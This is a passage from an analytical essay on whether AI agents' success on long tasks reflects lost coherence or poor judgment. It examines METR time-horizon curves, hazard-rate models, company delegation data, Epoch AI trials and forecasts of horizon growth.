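| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Sixteen times the horizon | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

People do better than models at tasks far beyond their respective horizons but worse at tasks well short of them, so a lower *k* is not better at every task length. For people, with *k* = 0.37 and a horizon of an hour and a half, the formula gives a 22% success rate at 12 hours, which agrees with METR's human results.

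Newer models had lower hazard rates at all lengths, but *k* showed no clear trend as models improved. Hamilton found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had about the same overall hazard as people but a higher *k*. He suggests that people are better at correcting errors. If he is right, the objection has some support, since pursuing a goal over a long task includes correcting mistakes. But he warns that the estimates are based on limited data. The Weibull curve fitted better than METR's for seven models and worse for seven others.

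### What a 12-hour horizon implies at 99%

Many jobs need an agent that almost never fails, and the curves disagree most about those. To find the 99% horizon, set *S(t)* to 0.99 and solve for *t*:

t = T × (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5)^(1/k) ≈ T × 0.0145^(1/k)

With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes if *k* = 1 and 37 seconds if *k* = 0.6. An employer who needs 99% reliability could hand over a short email if *k* = 1, but hardly anything if *k* = 0.6.

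Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". He notes that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, yet the Weibull curve makes the 99% horizon a twentieth as long. With *k* = 0.37, the Weibull curve also implies that people with a 12-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about half a second. Skilled professionals are certainly reliable for longer than that, so the curve seems to be wrong for very short tasks, at least for people.

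METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short. Faulty tasks would also distort the result, since one impossible task in a set of 100 would limit even a perfect agent to 99%. Hamilton estimates that separating the two curves at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

The disagreement also affects forecasts. Ord points out that if the hazard rate falls by the same factor at every task length, the horizons for all success rates grow equally fast. If they double every 3.6 months, the latest doubling time, the 99% horizon would reach 12 hours about 22 months after the 50% horizon if *k* is 1, and about three years after if *k* is 0.6.

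### Easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve

METR's curve compares different tasks and doesn't follow an agent through a single one, so the falling hazard rate may come from the mix of tasks. Hamilton instead takes it to mean that agents become less likely to fail the longer they work, writing that models get better over time.

Suppose half of the tasks use a programming language that an agent knows perfectly, and it always solves them. The other half use a language it knows poorly, and each extra hour of work has a 50% chance of including something the agent can't do. The agent fails every attempt at a task that includes such an obstacle and succeeds on every attempt at the rest.

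| Task length | Tasks the agent can solve | Apparent hazard rate for the latest hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 75% | 25% |
| 2 hours | 62.5% | 17% |
| 3 hours | 56% | 10% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 6% |

The apparent hazard rate falls steeply because most of the longer tasks the agent can still do are in the language it knows. The agent never gets better or worse during a task, and chance doesn't affect any single run, because the agent either always solves a given task or never does.

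Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 essay, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that it applies to METR's data. If a model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, a mix of tasks with constant hazard rates can exactly reproduce the METR curve, and so can a mix in which the hazard rate rises during every task. In a simulation with a constant hazard rate and tasks of varying difficulty, the fitted *k* was 0.53, although the true value was 1. A fitted value of 0.6 is therefore no evidence that agents become more reliable as a task goes on.

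The gap between people and models could have a similar cause. METR's human curve combines people of different ability, while each model has its own curve. Even if every person had a constant hazard rate, the most able people would account for most successes on long tasks, so the combined curve would fall more slowly than one with a single constant hazard rate.

Repeated runs show how much tasks vary. At tasks of around two hours, as mentioned earlier, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Suppose it had an even chance on each of the rest. Its overall success rate would be 50%, but after one success at a task, its chance of succeeding at the same task again would be:

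(1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5²) / 0.5 ≈ 83%

If length alone determined the odds, this figure would be 50%. An employer who wants to know whether GPT-5 can do a two-hour job would therefore learn a lot from trying it once. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) draws a related distinction between an agent's chance of success at a task of average difficulty and its chance at a task picked at random. When success rates are high, the agent is less likely to succeed at the random task, because a few very hard tasks pull the average down.

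Repeated runs can also help estimate how the hazard rate changes within a task, since they separate differences between tasks from chance. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* applies this method to METR's data and estimates a typical *k* of about 1.9 for the leading models, which would mean the hazard rate rises. But with only the tasks that have measured human times, it can't rule out a constant or falling rate for any of these models. The method also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the start, the estimate of *k* will be too high.

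### The same steps in a longer task

The paper tests that assumption with the artificial tasks mentioned earlier, chains of simple arithmetic. The model starts with a number and, at each step, multiplies by one number from a list and adds another. The first 24 steps of the 48-step version are identical to the 24-step version. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The open model gpt-oss-20b showed a larger drop, 31.5 percentage points, at twice these lengths.

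In another experiment with Qwen3-8B, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when they were the last steps of the task and 13.4% when 24 more steps followed. The low rate in the shorter task shows that the model had the skill to do these steps. Most of the increase came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, which added only 144 tokens. With gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the increase, and part of the rest may have come from asking the model for more steps.

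When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate number, its failure rates fell to roughly those of a short task. A scaffold could get a similar benefit by splitting long work into pieces, but only if something checks the intermediate results, as Lean did in the Fermat project.

These results support part of premise 1, but they don't show drift, since the models kept working on the sum but made more mistakes. METR's declining curve is even weaker evidence. A fixed chance of error at each step, missing skills, self-conditioning and harder steps in longer tasks could all produce it in an agent that never drifts from its goal.

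Benchmarks that already run each task several times could separate some of these causes with little extra work. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* recommends using tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps, and recording at fixed checkpoints whether each run is still correct. If agents failed the shared steps more often in the longer tasks, length would be causing the extra failures, but if they failed at the same step regardless of length, they would probably lack a skill it requires.

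## How models do on real work of several hours

Software can tell whether an agent has succeeded at a chain of arithmetic or one of METR's programming tasks, but it can't do this for most jobs. Such checks matter for training as well as testing, because developers improve agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this works well for programming and maths but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show, as in choosing a research direction. Models could therefore get much better at checkable tasks without getting much better at ordinary work.

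An agent can fail at ordinary work for several reasons, and only failures caused by lost coherence support premise 1. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare two versions of a program, and it compares the wrong ones. The agent may have forgotten which versions the researcher named (lost coherence). The team may have replaced one of them last week without telling the agent (missing context), or the agent may have thought an older version would make a fairer comparison (poor judgment). The request may also have been ambiguous about which version it meant (unclear instructions).

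### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how agents do on work that the company's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

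These tasks are jobs that staff happened to delegate, not tasks chosen for a test. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from September, describes how the company judged success at that point. An AI classifier assessed the tasks whose outcomes it could establish, and OpenAI left out the rest. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so some of these details may have changed.

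Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes some of the messiest work. You can check an agent's repair of a crashed program by running the program, but if the agent recommends a line of research, there may be no clear result for months. So even these figures may over-represent tasks that are easy to check.

OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned which jobs agents do well, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the models. If they began to trust agents with harder jobs, the success rate would understate the improvement. The September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks, which suggests the second effect is real, although it doesn't show whether the tasks within each time band became harder.

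"Without human intervention" is a demanding standard. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that was also true of the tasks behind the March figure of 13%, agents completed more than 26% of them, counting successes with help. People also ask their colleagues questions during a day's work, and without a comparable rate for people, it is hard to tell whether 35% is low.

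Knowing why researchers intervened would be very useful for evaluating premise 1. A researcher might remind the agent of a forgotten requirement, give it a password, stop a pointless experiment or explain what the request meant. These reasons correspond to the four causes above, but the published rates combine them. OpenAI already uses a classifier to judge success and could have it label each intervention by cause.

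Success also varied with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users. Monitoring resembles running a vending machine, because an agent can learn most of what it needs from the latest readings. Code for serving models has to fit a large existing system. Difficulty keeping many dependent decisions consistent could explain the difference, but writing this code may just require more skill or more unwritten knowledge, and the tasks may also differ in length.

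Researchers complain mainly about agents' judgment. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. None of these remarks are about agents forgetting what they were doing. The absence of such complaints is only weak evidence of coherence, though, because a researcher who sees an agent losing track of its task can stop it early and think no more about it.

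Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The estimate weights tasks by the time a person would need, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because an agent counts as leading a task even if a person intervenes several times.

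### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on those in METR's original set, which are easier to do and to check. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, horizons based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam inferred the horizons on METR's side from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

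Naam also gives larger ratios, comparing the companies' data with the strongest models available on 1 September. He puts those models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google's data come from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. If Naam used the same internal horizons for the smaller ratios, the matching estimates from METR's chart are 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. The smaller ratios are fairer because they compare like with like.

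Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

The twelve-minute figure is consistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, though it may look implausibly short. METR's curve, described earlier, can be drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month by treating every task in the shorter band as taking 2.8 hours and every task in the longer band as taking 5.7 hours. These are the bands' midpoints on METR's scale, where each doubling of task length counts equally.

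| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizons are rough, especially at 80%, because estimating them requires extending the curve far below two hours. But they suggest that gains on checkable tasks partly carry over to real work. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's latest update. The 80% horizon hardly grew, which agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon at that success rate rose much more slowly from June to October than expected from METR's chart. Agents seem to have become able to do longer jobs some of the time without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

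Another possible explanation, one of three objections that Naam answers, is that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a mistake, or to use data that someone has deleted. METR checks its tasks in advance, but nobody checks a request typed in the middle of a working day. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

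The same curve shows how much this could matter. Here is the 80% horizon on the tasks that agents could have completed, for different assumed shares of impossible tasks.

| Share of impossible tasks | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 77 minutes |

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would have tripled instead of barely growing, so the slow growth Naam observes could come from the tasks rather than the agents. Impossible tasks would not explain the whole gap, though. Even a horizon of 77 minutes is only about a fifth of the 6.6 hours that METR's chart suggests, and 30% is probably a high estimate.

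A second objection is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, because it combines abilities that vary from model to model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 for maths and 164 for software, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 for software. Estimating a horizon for software tasks from the overall score would therefore overstate GPT-6 Astra's. But its software score is only two points below its overall score, about the same as the gap between the overall scores of Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 162, so the difference is unlikely to explain much of a 33-fold gap.

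The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Anthropic hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, which Naam calls irresponsible, so he uses little or no data from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) doesn't fill the gap, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR did estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on clearly defined tasks, but this doesn't show how they do on messier ones. Even a large lead for Anthropic would not affect the ratio of 33, because that compares OpenAI's internal results with estimates for the models that produced them.

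Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, and argues that tests with automatic scoring favour clearly defined tasks. Missing context could explain much of the gap, since METR designs its tasks for newcomers. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a two-hour task there might take a newcomer a day. An agent is a newcomer whenever it starts with an empty context window. Unclear instructions would have a similar effect, since an agent that has to ask what a request means has not completed it unaided. The gap is strong evidence that METR's horizons overstate what agents do alone in a real workplace, but much weaker evidence that agents lose coherence there, because success rates don't show how the failures happened.

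### Epoch AI's own work

In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Evaluators judged the results against the requirements they would set for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it.

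In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an employee. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic is far ahead.

A model that meets 65% of the requirements on average may still complete very few tasks in full. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would meet all ten 60% of the time. A model could therefore go from almost never producing acceptable work to usually producing it while its average score rose from 65% to 95%.

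The choice of tasks also makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing the test even as they take over more of the staff's work.

One reported failure comes fairly close to lost coherence. GPT-6 Astra was assigned a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Setting the limit that low was poor judgment, and basing a conclusion on the mistake made it a compounding error. It is less clear whether the agent forgot the limit or remembered it but didn't realise what it would do. Epoch could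 test this by giving a new copy of the model the results together with the limit. If the copy spotted the problem at once, forgetting would be the more likely explanation.

The other failures look more like poor judgment. Models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Asked for a graphic, Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. The model had seen many examples of Epoch's style, but a designer who works there also knows which drafts colleagues rejected and why, so missing context may have contributed. The model might also have done better with an explicit instruction, such as "show only one comparison", than with examples alone.

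Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. This again suggests that length is not the main problem, since a long data analysis can require an agent to keep track of many more facts than making a single graphic does.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested judgment more directly by including tasks relevant to AI research that software can't easily score. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. An agent gets little useful feedback during this task. It can check that its code runs, but it takes someone who knows the field to judge whether the test would teach anyone something new.

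Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR considers newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". These findings are compatible if a design can clear the bar without being useful. A student's research proposal can be good enough to pass a course without being worth funding, and the best models' designs may be at about that level. On this reading, models have improved noticeably at a task with no automatic score but can't yet replace the people who do it.

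Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects it to remain difficult to establish how fast models are improving on tasks like these. A few grades from human experts can show that this year's designs are better than last year's, but not that ability doubles at a fixed interval.

A weak design could have any of four causes. The agent might have forgotten a requirement halfway through, not known which tests METR already has, misunderstood what METR wanted, or had an uninteresting idea. The grades cover only the finished design, so telling these causes apart would require the agents' logs.

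In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Lost coherence probably doesn't explain this, because reading and scoring one argument probably takes few steps and leaves little time to drift. If models judge badly even on short tasks, poor judgment probably also causes some of their failures on longer open-ended work, just as poor commercial judgment explained most of the losses in MMM-Bench. Someone who doubts that current models are generally capable can reasonably cite such failures, but as evidence of poor judgment rather than lost coherence.

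## Whether longer horizons answer the objection or postpone it

On METR's software tasks, the horizon of the leading models grew from minutes in 2023 to about a working week in 2026. Whether this answers the objection depends on how much coherence the objection demands, and people who make it can mean different things:

- **The fixed version** names a length, such as a working day. It says that a general system can do tasks of that length and that models can't.
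- **The comparative version** says that models' success falls faster than people's as tasks get longer.
- **The unlimited version** says that a general agent has no horizon at all, because length alone never defeats it.

### A working day

The fixed version is the easiest to test because, like Ngo's *t*-AGI, it replaces a vague demand with a specific figure. But it also has to specify a success rate and a kind of work.

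Models' time horizon at 50% success probably exceeded a working day in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6's was estimated at 12 hours, and it now exceeds a working day by a wide margin. Completing day-long tasks reliably is harder. Cotra points out that METR's task set then contained 19 software engineering tasks that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

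It isn't clear whether the 80% horizon of today's best models is longer than a working day. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon. METR says the two have grown at very similar rates, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours might have an 80% horizon of about four hours. Naam's estimate for September is much higher, at 26.7 hours. If four hours is right, one more doubling would bring the 80% horizon to a working day.

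A critic who insists on an 80% success rate should also say who has to meet it. The professionals METR hired would fail that standard on 12-hour tasks, since they succeeded at little more than 20% of them. But they were new to the work, and an employee who knows the job surely finishes an ordinary day's work far more often.

Models have overcome the fixed version of the objection at a 50% success rate on self-contained software tasks with automatic scoring, and may be close to doing so at 80%. They have not overcome it for work in general. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. No model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, though most of those failures looked like poor judgment rather than lost coherence.

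### Falling off faster than people

Longer horizons alone can't answer the comparative version of the objection. If a model's horizon grows tenfold and its success curve keeps the same shape, the model does ten-hour tasks as well as it used to do one-hour tasks. But its success still falls just as steeply on tasks several times longer than its horizon.

Hamilton's values of *k*, about 0.6 for models and 0.37 for people, suggest that models' performance does fall off faster. The models' *k* showed no clear trend as they improved.

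This comparison measures each side against its own horizon, however, and people's 50% horizon in METR's data was only about an hour and a half. Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 hours and the usual *k* of 0.6. Hamilton's curve then gives these success rates:

| Task length | Model | People in METR's data |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 77% | 28% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 10% |
| 160 hours (four weeks) | 20% | 2% |

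The two curves don't cross until about 7,900 hours, or nearly four working years, where both success rates are practically zero. A model's success rate could therefore fall faster than people's as tasks get longer and still be higher at every length anyone is likely to test.

These figures understate how well people do. They imply that nine in ten professionals fail at jobs that last a week, which nobody believes, and most of the human column extrapolates far beyond the tasks people attempted. If people's true horizon were also 40 hours, they would succeed at 31% of the four-week tasks and the model at 20%, and the comparative version would matter a great deal.

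The values of *k* are also a poor guide to what happens within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same values. A better test would give people and current models the same chain of steps, both alone and as the start of a longer task. Qwen3-8B made more mistakes on the same steps when more steps followed. People might too, if they get tired or bored. Until someone runs that test, the comparative version remains a reasonable but unconfirmed suspicion.

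### No horizon at all

Taken literally, the unlimited version excludes every human. A working life of 40 years contains about 80,000 hours, so no one can finish a task that needs 100,000 hours of their own work. People also abandon projects, forget why they started them and make mistakes they can't undo. Even Gorenstein announced that the classification of the finite simple groups was complete two decades too early.

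A defender of the unlimited version could reply that people fail at long tasks because they lack time, money or skill, not because the tasks are long. This is more plausible, but people also lose track of things, which is why they keep diaries and hold meetings. If the defender counts people as general agents when they use these aids, models should be allowed notes and colleagues too. A defender who replies that people lose track less than models do has switched to the comparative version.

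Forecasters still use the idea of an unlimited horizon. Someone who can run a project for one month can usually run one for two, because both need the same planning, record-keeping and correction of mistakes. Beyond some length, tasks may require no new skills, and a system that had mastered the skills needed up to that point could handle tasks of any length. But a horizon that grows exponentially is always finite, so if AI ever becomes general in this sense, its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

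Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original paper, calls this a good argument, but adds that forecasts based on it are extremely sensitive to how much faster than exponential the growth is. In a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a single setting controls how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. Kwa says that changing this setting can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates programming from 2028 to 2050.

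A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together, infinitely many of them, then take:

3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite in three years. It would never become infinite if each doubling took 10% more time, and growth would keep slowing. The two assumptions give similar results for the near future. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after about 16 months if doublings get shorter, 20 if they stay the same and 26 if they get longer. Measurements over the next year or two may therefore not be enough to tell which assumption is right.

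The evidence so far doesn't favour the idea that horizons will reach infinity on a definite date, as they would on a hyperbolic curve. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one. Growth has been faster since 2024, but that could be a single increase in the growth rate rather than continuing acceleration.

The argument makes a period of faster growth likely, but not an infinite horizon. If some mistakes are irreversible, even a very capable agent will have a finite horizon, as people do.

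### Cotra's forecasts

Forecasters have had trouble keeping up even with ordinary exponential growth. When Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, the trend since 2019 implied a leading 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by December. Because growth seemed to have sped up, she raised her median guess to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

Seven weeks later, on 5 March, she wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She was also impressed by projects outside METR's task set, such as a working C compiler written by agents, which would have taken a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

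Faisal reports a horizon of roughly 40 hours, a working week, for November. That is at the top of Cotra's original range, so her January median was too low. Her March guess now looks too high, but it may not be far off. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or just under five months at the current pace. Counting from the release of GPT-6 Astra in early September, the trend would reach 100 hours in late January 2027.

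Older forecasts look less accurate now. The long-run trend in METR's original paper implied a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. Reaching that from 40 hours takes only two more doublings, which would be complete in spring 2027 at the current pace, or in late 2027 at the old pace of seven months per doubling.

### From a working week to a working year

The same arithmetic shows when models might reach a task that takes a person a full working year. The number of doublings from 40 hours to 2,000 is:

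log₂(2,000 / 40) ≈ 5.6

The table uses METR's latest and original doubling times, counts from September 2026 and assumes that the 80% horizon is four hours.

| Starting point | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% success | 5.6 | 20 months (May 2028) | 40 months (late 2029) |
| 4 hours at 80% success | 9.0 | 32 months (May 2029) | 63 months (late 2031) |

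The same calculation in February, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, would have given 7.4 doublings, or 27 months at the faster pace and 52 at the slower one. The faster pace leads to spring 2028, almost the same date as in the table, because growth since February has roughly followed the trend.

An error in today's horizon would move the date relatively little. Even a factor of 2.3, ErnestScribbler's figure for a systematic error in the human times, is only 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by about four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one.

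The bigger assumption is that the doubling time stays the same. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's method doesn't use models' release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential trend is purely an observed pattern, and its causes could change. Companies have recently increased the computing power they use for reinforcement learning very quickly, and they can't keep up that pace once it makes up a large share of the computing power they use for all training.

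AI could counteract this by speeding up AI research. METR's assessment suggests that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what that would require. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both experiments and researchers' work. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas, Cotra guesses that the speed-up in their work is now about tenfold.

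If better AI speeds up research further, doublings will get shorter. But Cotra also explains that ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. A constant doubling time requires the growing help from AI to balance the growing difficulty of research, so it isn't a cautious middle assumption.

A projection also assumes that each doubling of task length is about equally hard, and nobody has measured enough tasks lasting between a week and a year to check this.

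Finally, the result applies only to tasks like METR's. On the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate, the 50% horizon estimated earlier was about two and a quarter hours in October and had been doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would reach a working year in late 2030. The 80% horizon on those tasks hardly grew, so extending its trend gives no useful date.

### What a horizon of years would mean

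Kwa doubts that very long horizons have a clear meaning. He asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or that it can do the whole project with no one to talk to. METR's tasks can't settle this because none of them involves a conversation with a person. They are also all self-contained, whereas most jobs that last for months require people to work together. Researchers who chose different kinds of long task could reasonably find quite different trends.

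The two readings require very different amounts of coherence. A manager who meets an employee every Monday can notice when the project has drifted and correct it, so the employee only has to stay on course for a week at a time. Without a manager, one mistake in the first month could waste the remaining 35 months. An AI might have a three-year horizon on the first reading and a three-week horizon on the second.

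Cotra also questions whether year-long tasks exist in the same way as hour-long ones. Several people can't usefully share the fixing of one bug, because each step depends on the last. But a team can divide a month-long software project, and almost has to divide one that takes years. She suggests that many long projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. A mathematician who spends a year on one hard conjecture may be a rare exception.

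If this were entirely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. Some would manage and divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and with good records no single agent would need to understand the whole project. A finite horizon would then be enough to answer the unlimited version of the objection, although the credit would go to the organisation as much as to the model.

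Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from a sense of the bigger picture that a task list can't capture. Dividing a six-month project into tasks that workers could do without that sense might itself take two months, or about 330 working hours, which is three doublings beyond the present horizon. The second Fermat run fits her doubt quite well, since the 1,000 agents divided up the work themselves but started from milestones that people had given them.

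### Moving thresholds and trusting trends

Defenders of current models complain that critics keep moving the threshold. The complaint is fair against anyone who said in 2025 that models couldn't do a day's work and now demands a month's without explaining why. It is less fair against the best-known critics, because few of them named a task length. When METR's chart was new and the leading horizon was under two hours, Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, granted that some of it made sense but doubted that it meant very much. He was rejecting the measure, so he had no threshold to move. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus later wrote that models lack persistent goals, again without saying how long a goal would have to persist. This vagueness is a weakness, because no result clearly counts against such claims.

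Raising a threshold can also be reasonable. Running a vending machine for a simulated year, for example, turned out to require less coherence than it seemed to. A critic may then ask for a harder test, but should say what was wrong with the old one and set the new standard before models attempt the test.

Critics reply that defenders mistake a trend for an ability. If the objection is about GPT-6 Astra, a chart suggesting that some model will do a year's work in 2028 doesn't answer it. Naam argues that extrapolating trends has already misled people. By his estimate, *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, implied 80% horizons more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google observed in their own work.

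The trend does count against a different claim, that language models can never become coherent over long tasks. A limit of that kind should have made horizons level off, and METR has seen no sign of this. People who said in 2023 that errors must build up until long tasks became impossible made a prediction that has done badly so far.

Defenders can also cite reports about current models. In Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), early users who had used more than 20 billion tokens report that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. One billion tokens is about 40 times as many as in a typical run of the first vending-machine test, though in both cases many of the tokens are probably the same text reread. The account is weaker evidence than a controlled test because it gives users' impressions and no count of failures, but it concerns coherence directly, unlike a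 horizon measurement.

Both sides could agree in advance on what certain results would mean.

| Result | Who would have to concede what |
|---|---|
| Models do at least 80% of day-long jobs unaided, including ones without an automatic score. | Critics would have to drop the fixed version for a working day. |
| Adding more steps to a task lowers models' accuracy on the shared steps no more than it lowers people's. | Critics would have to drop the comparative version. |
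| Horizons reach a working year, but added steps still hurt models much more than people. | Defenders would have to admit that skill, and not coherence, produced much of the growth. |
| Horizons stop growing at a few weeks, and logs show that agents are losing track of their goals. | Defenders would have to admit that the trend only postponed the objection. |
| METR's horizons reach months while those on companies' own tasks stay at a few hours. | Defenders would have to stop using METR's chart as evidence about ordinary work. Critics would still need logs to show that lost coherence explains the difference. |

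None of these results would refute the unlimited version of the objection, because an agent that finishes a ten-year project might still fail at a twenty-year one. Supporters of that version would have to say how much better an agent must be than a person with a notebook and colleagues.
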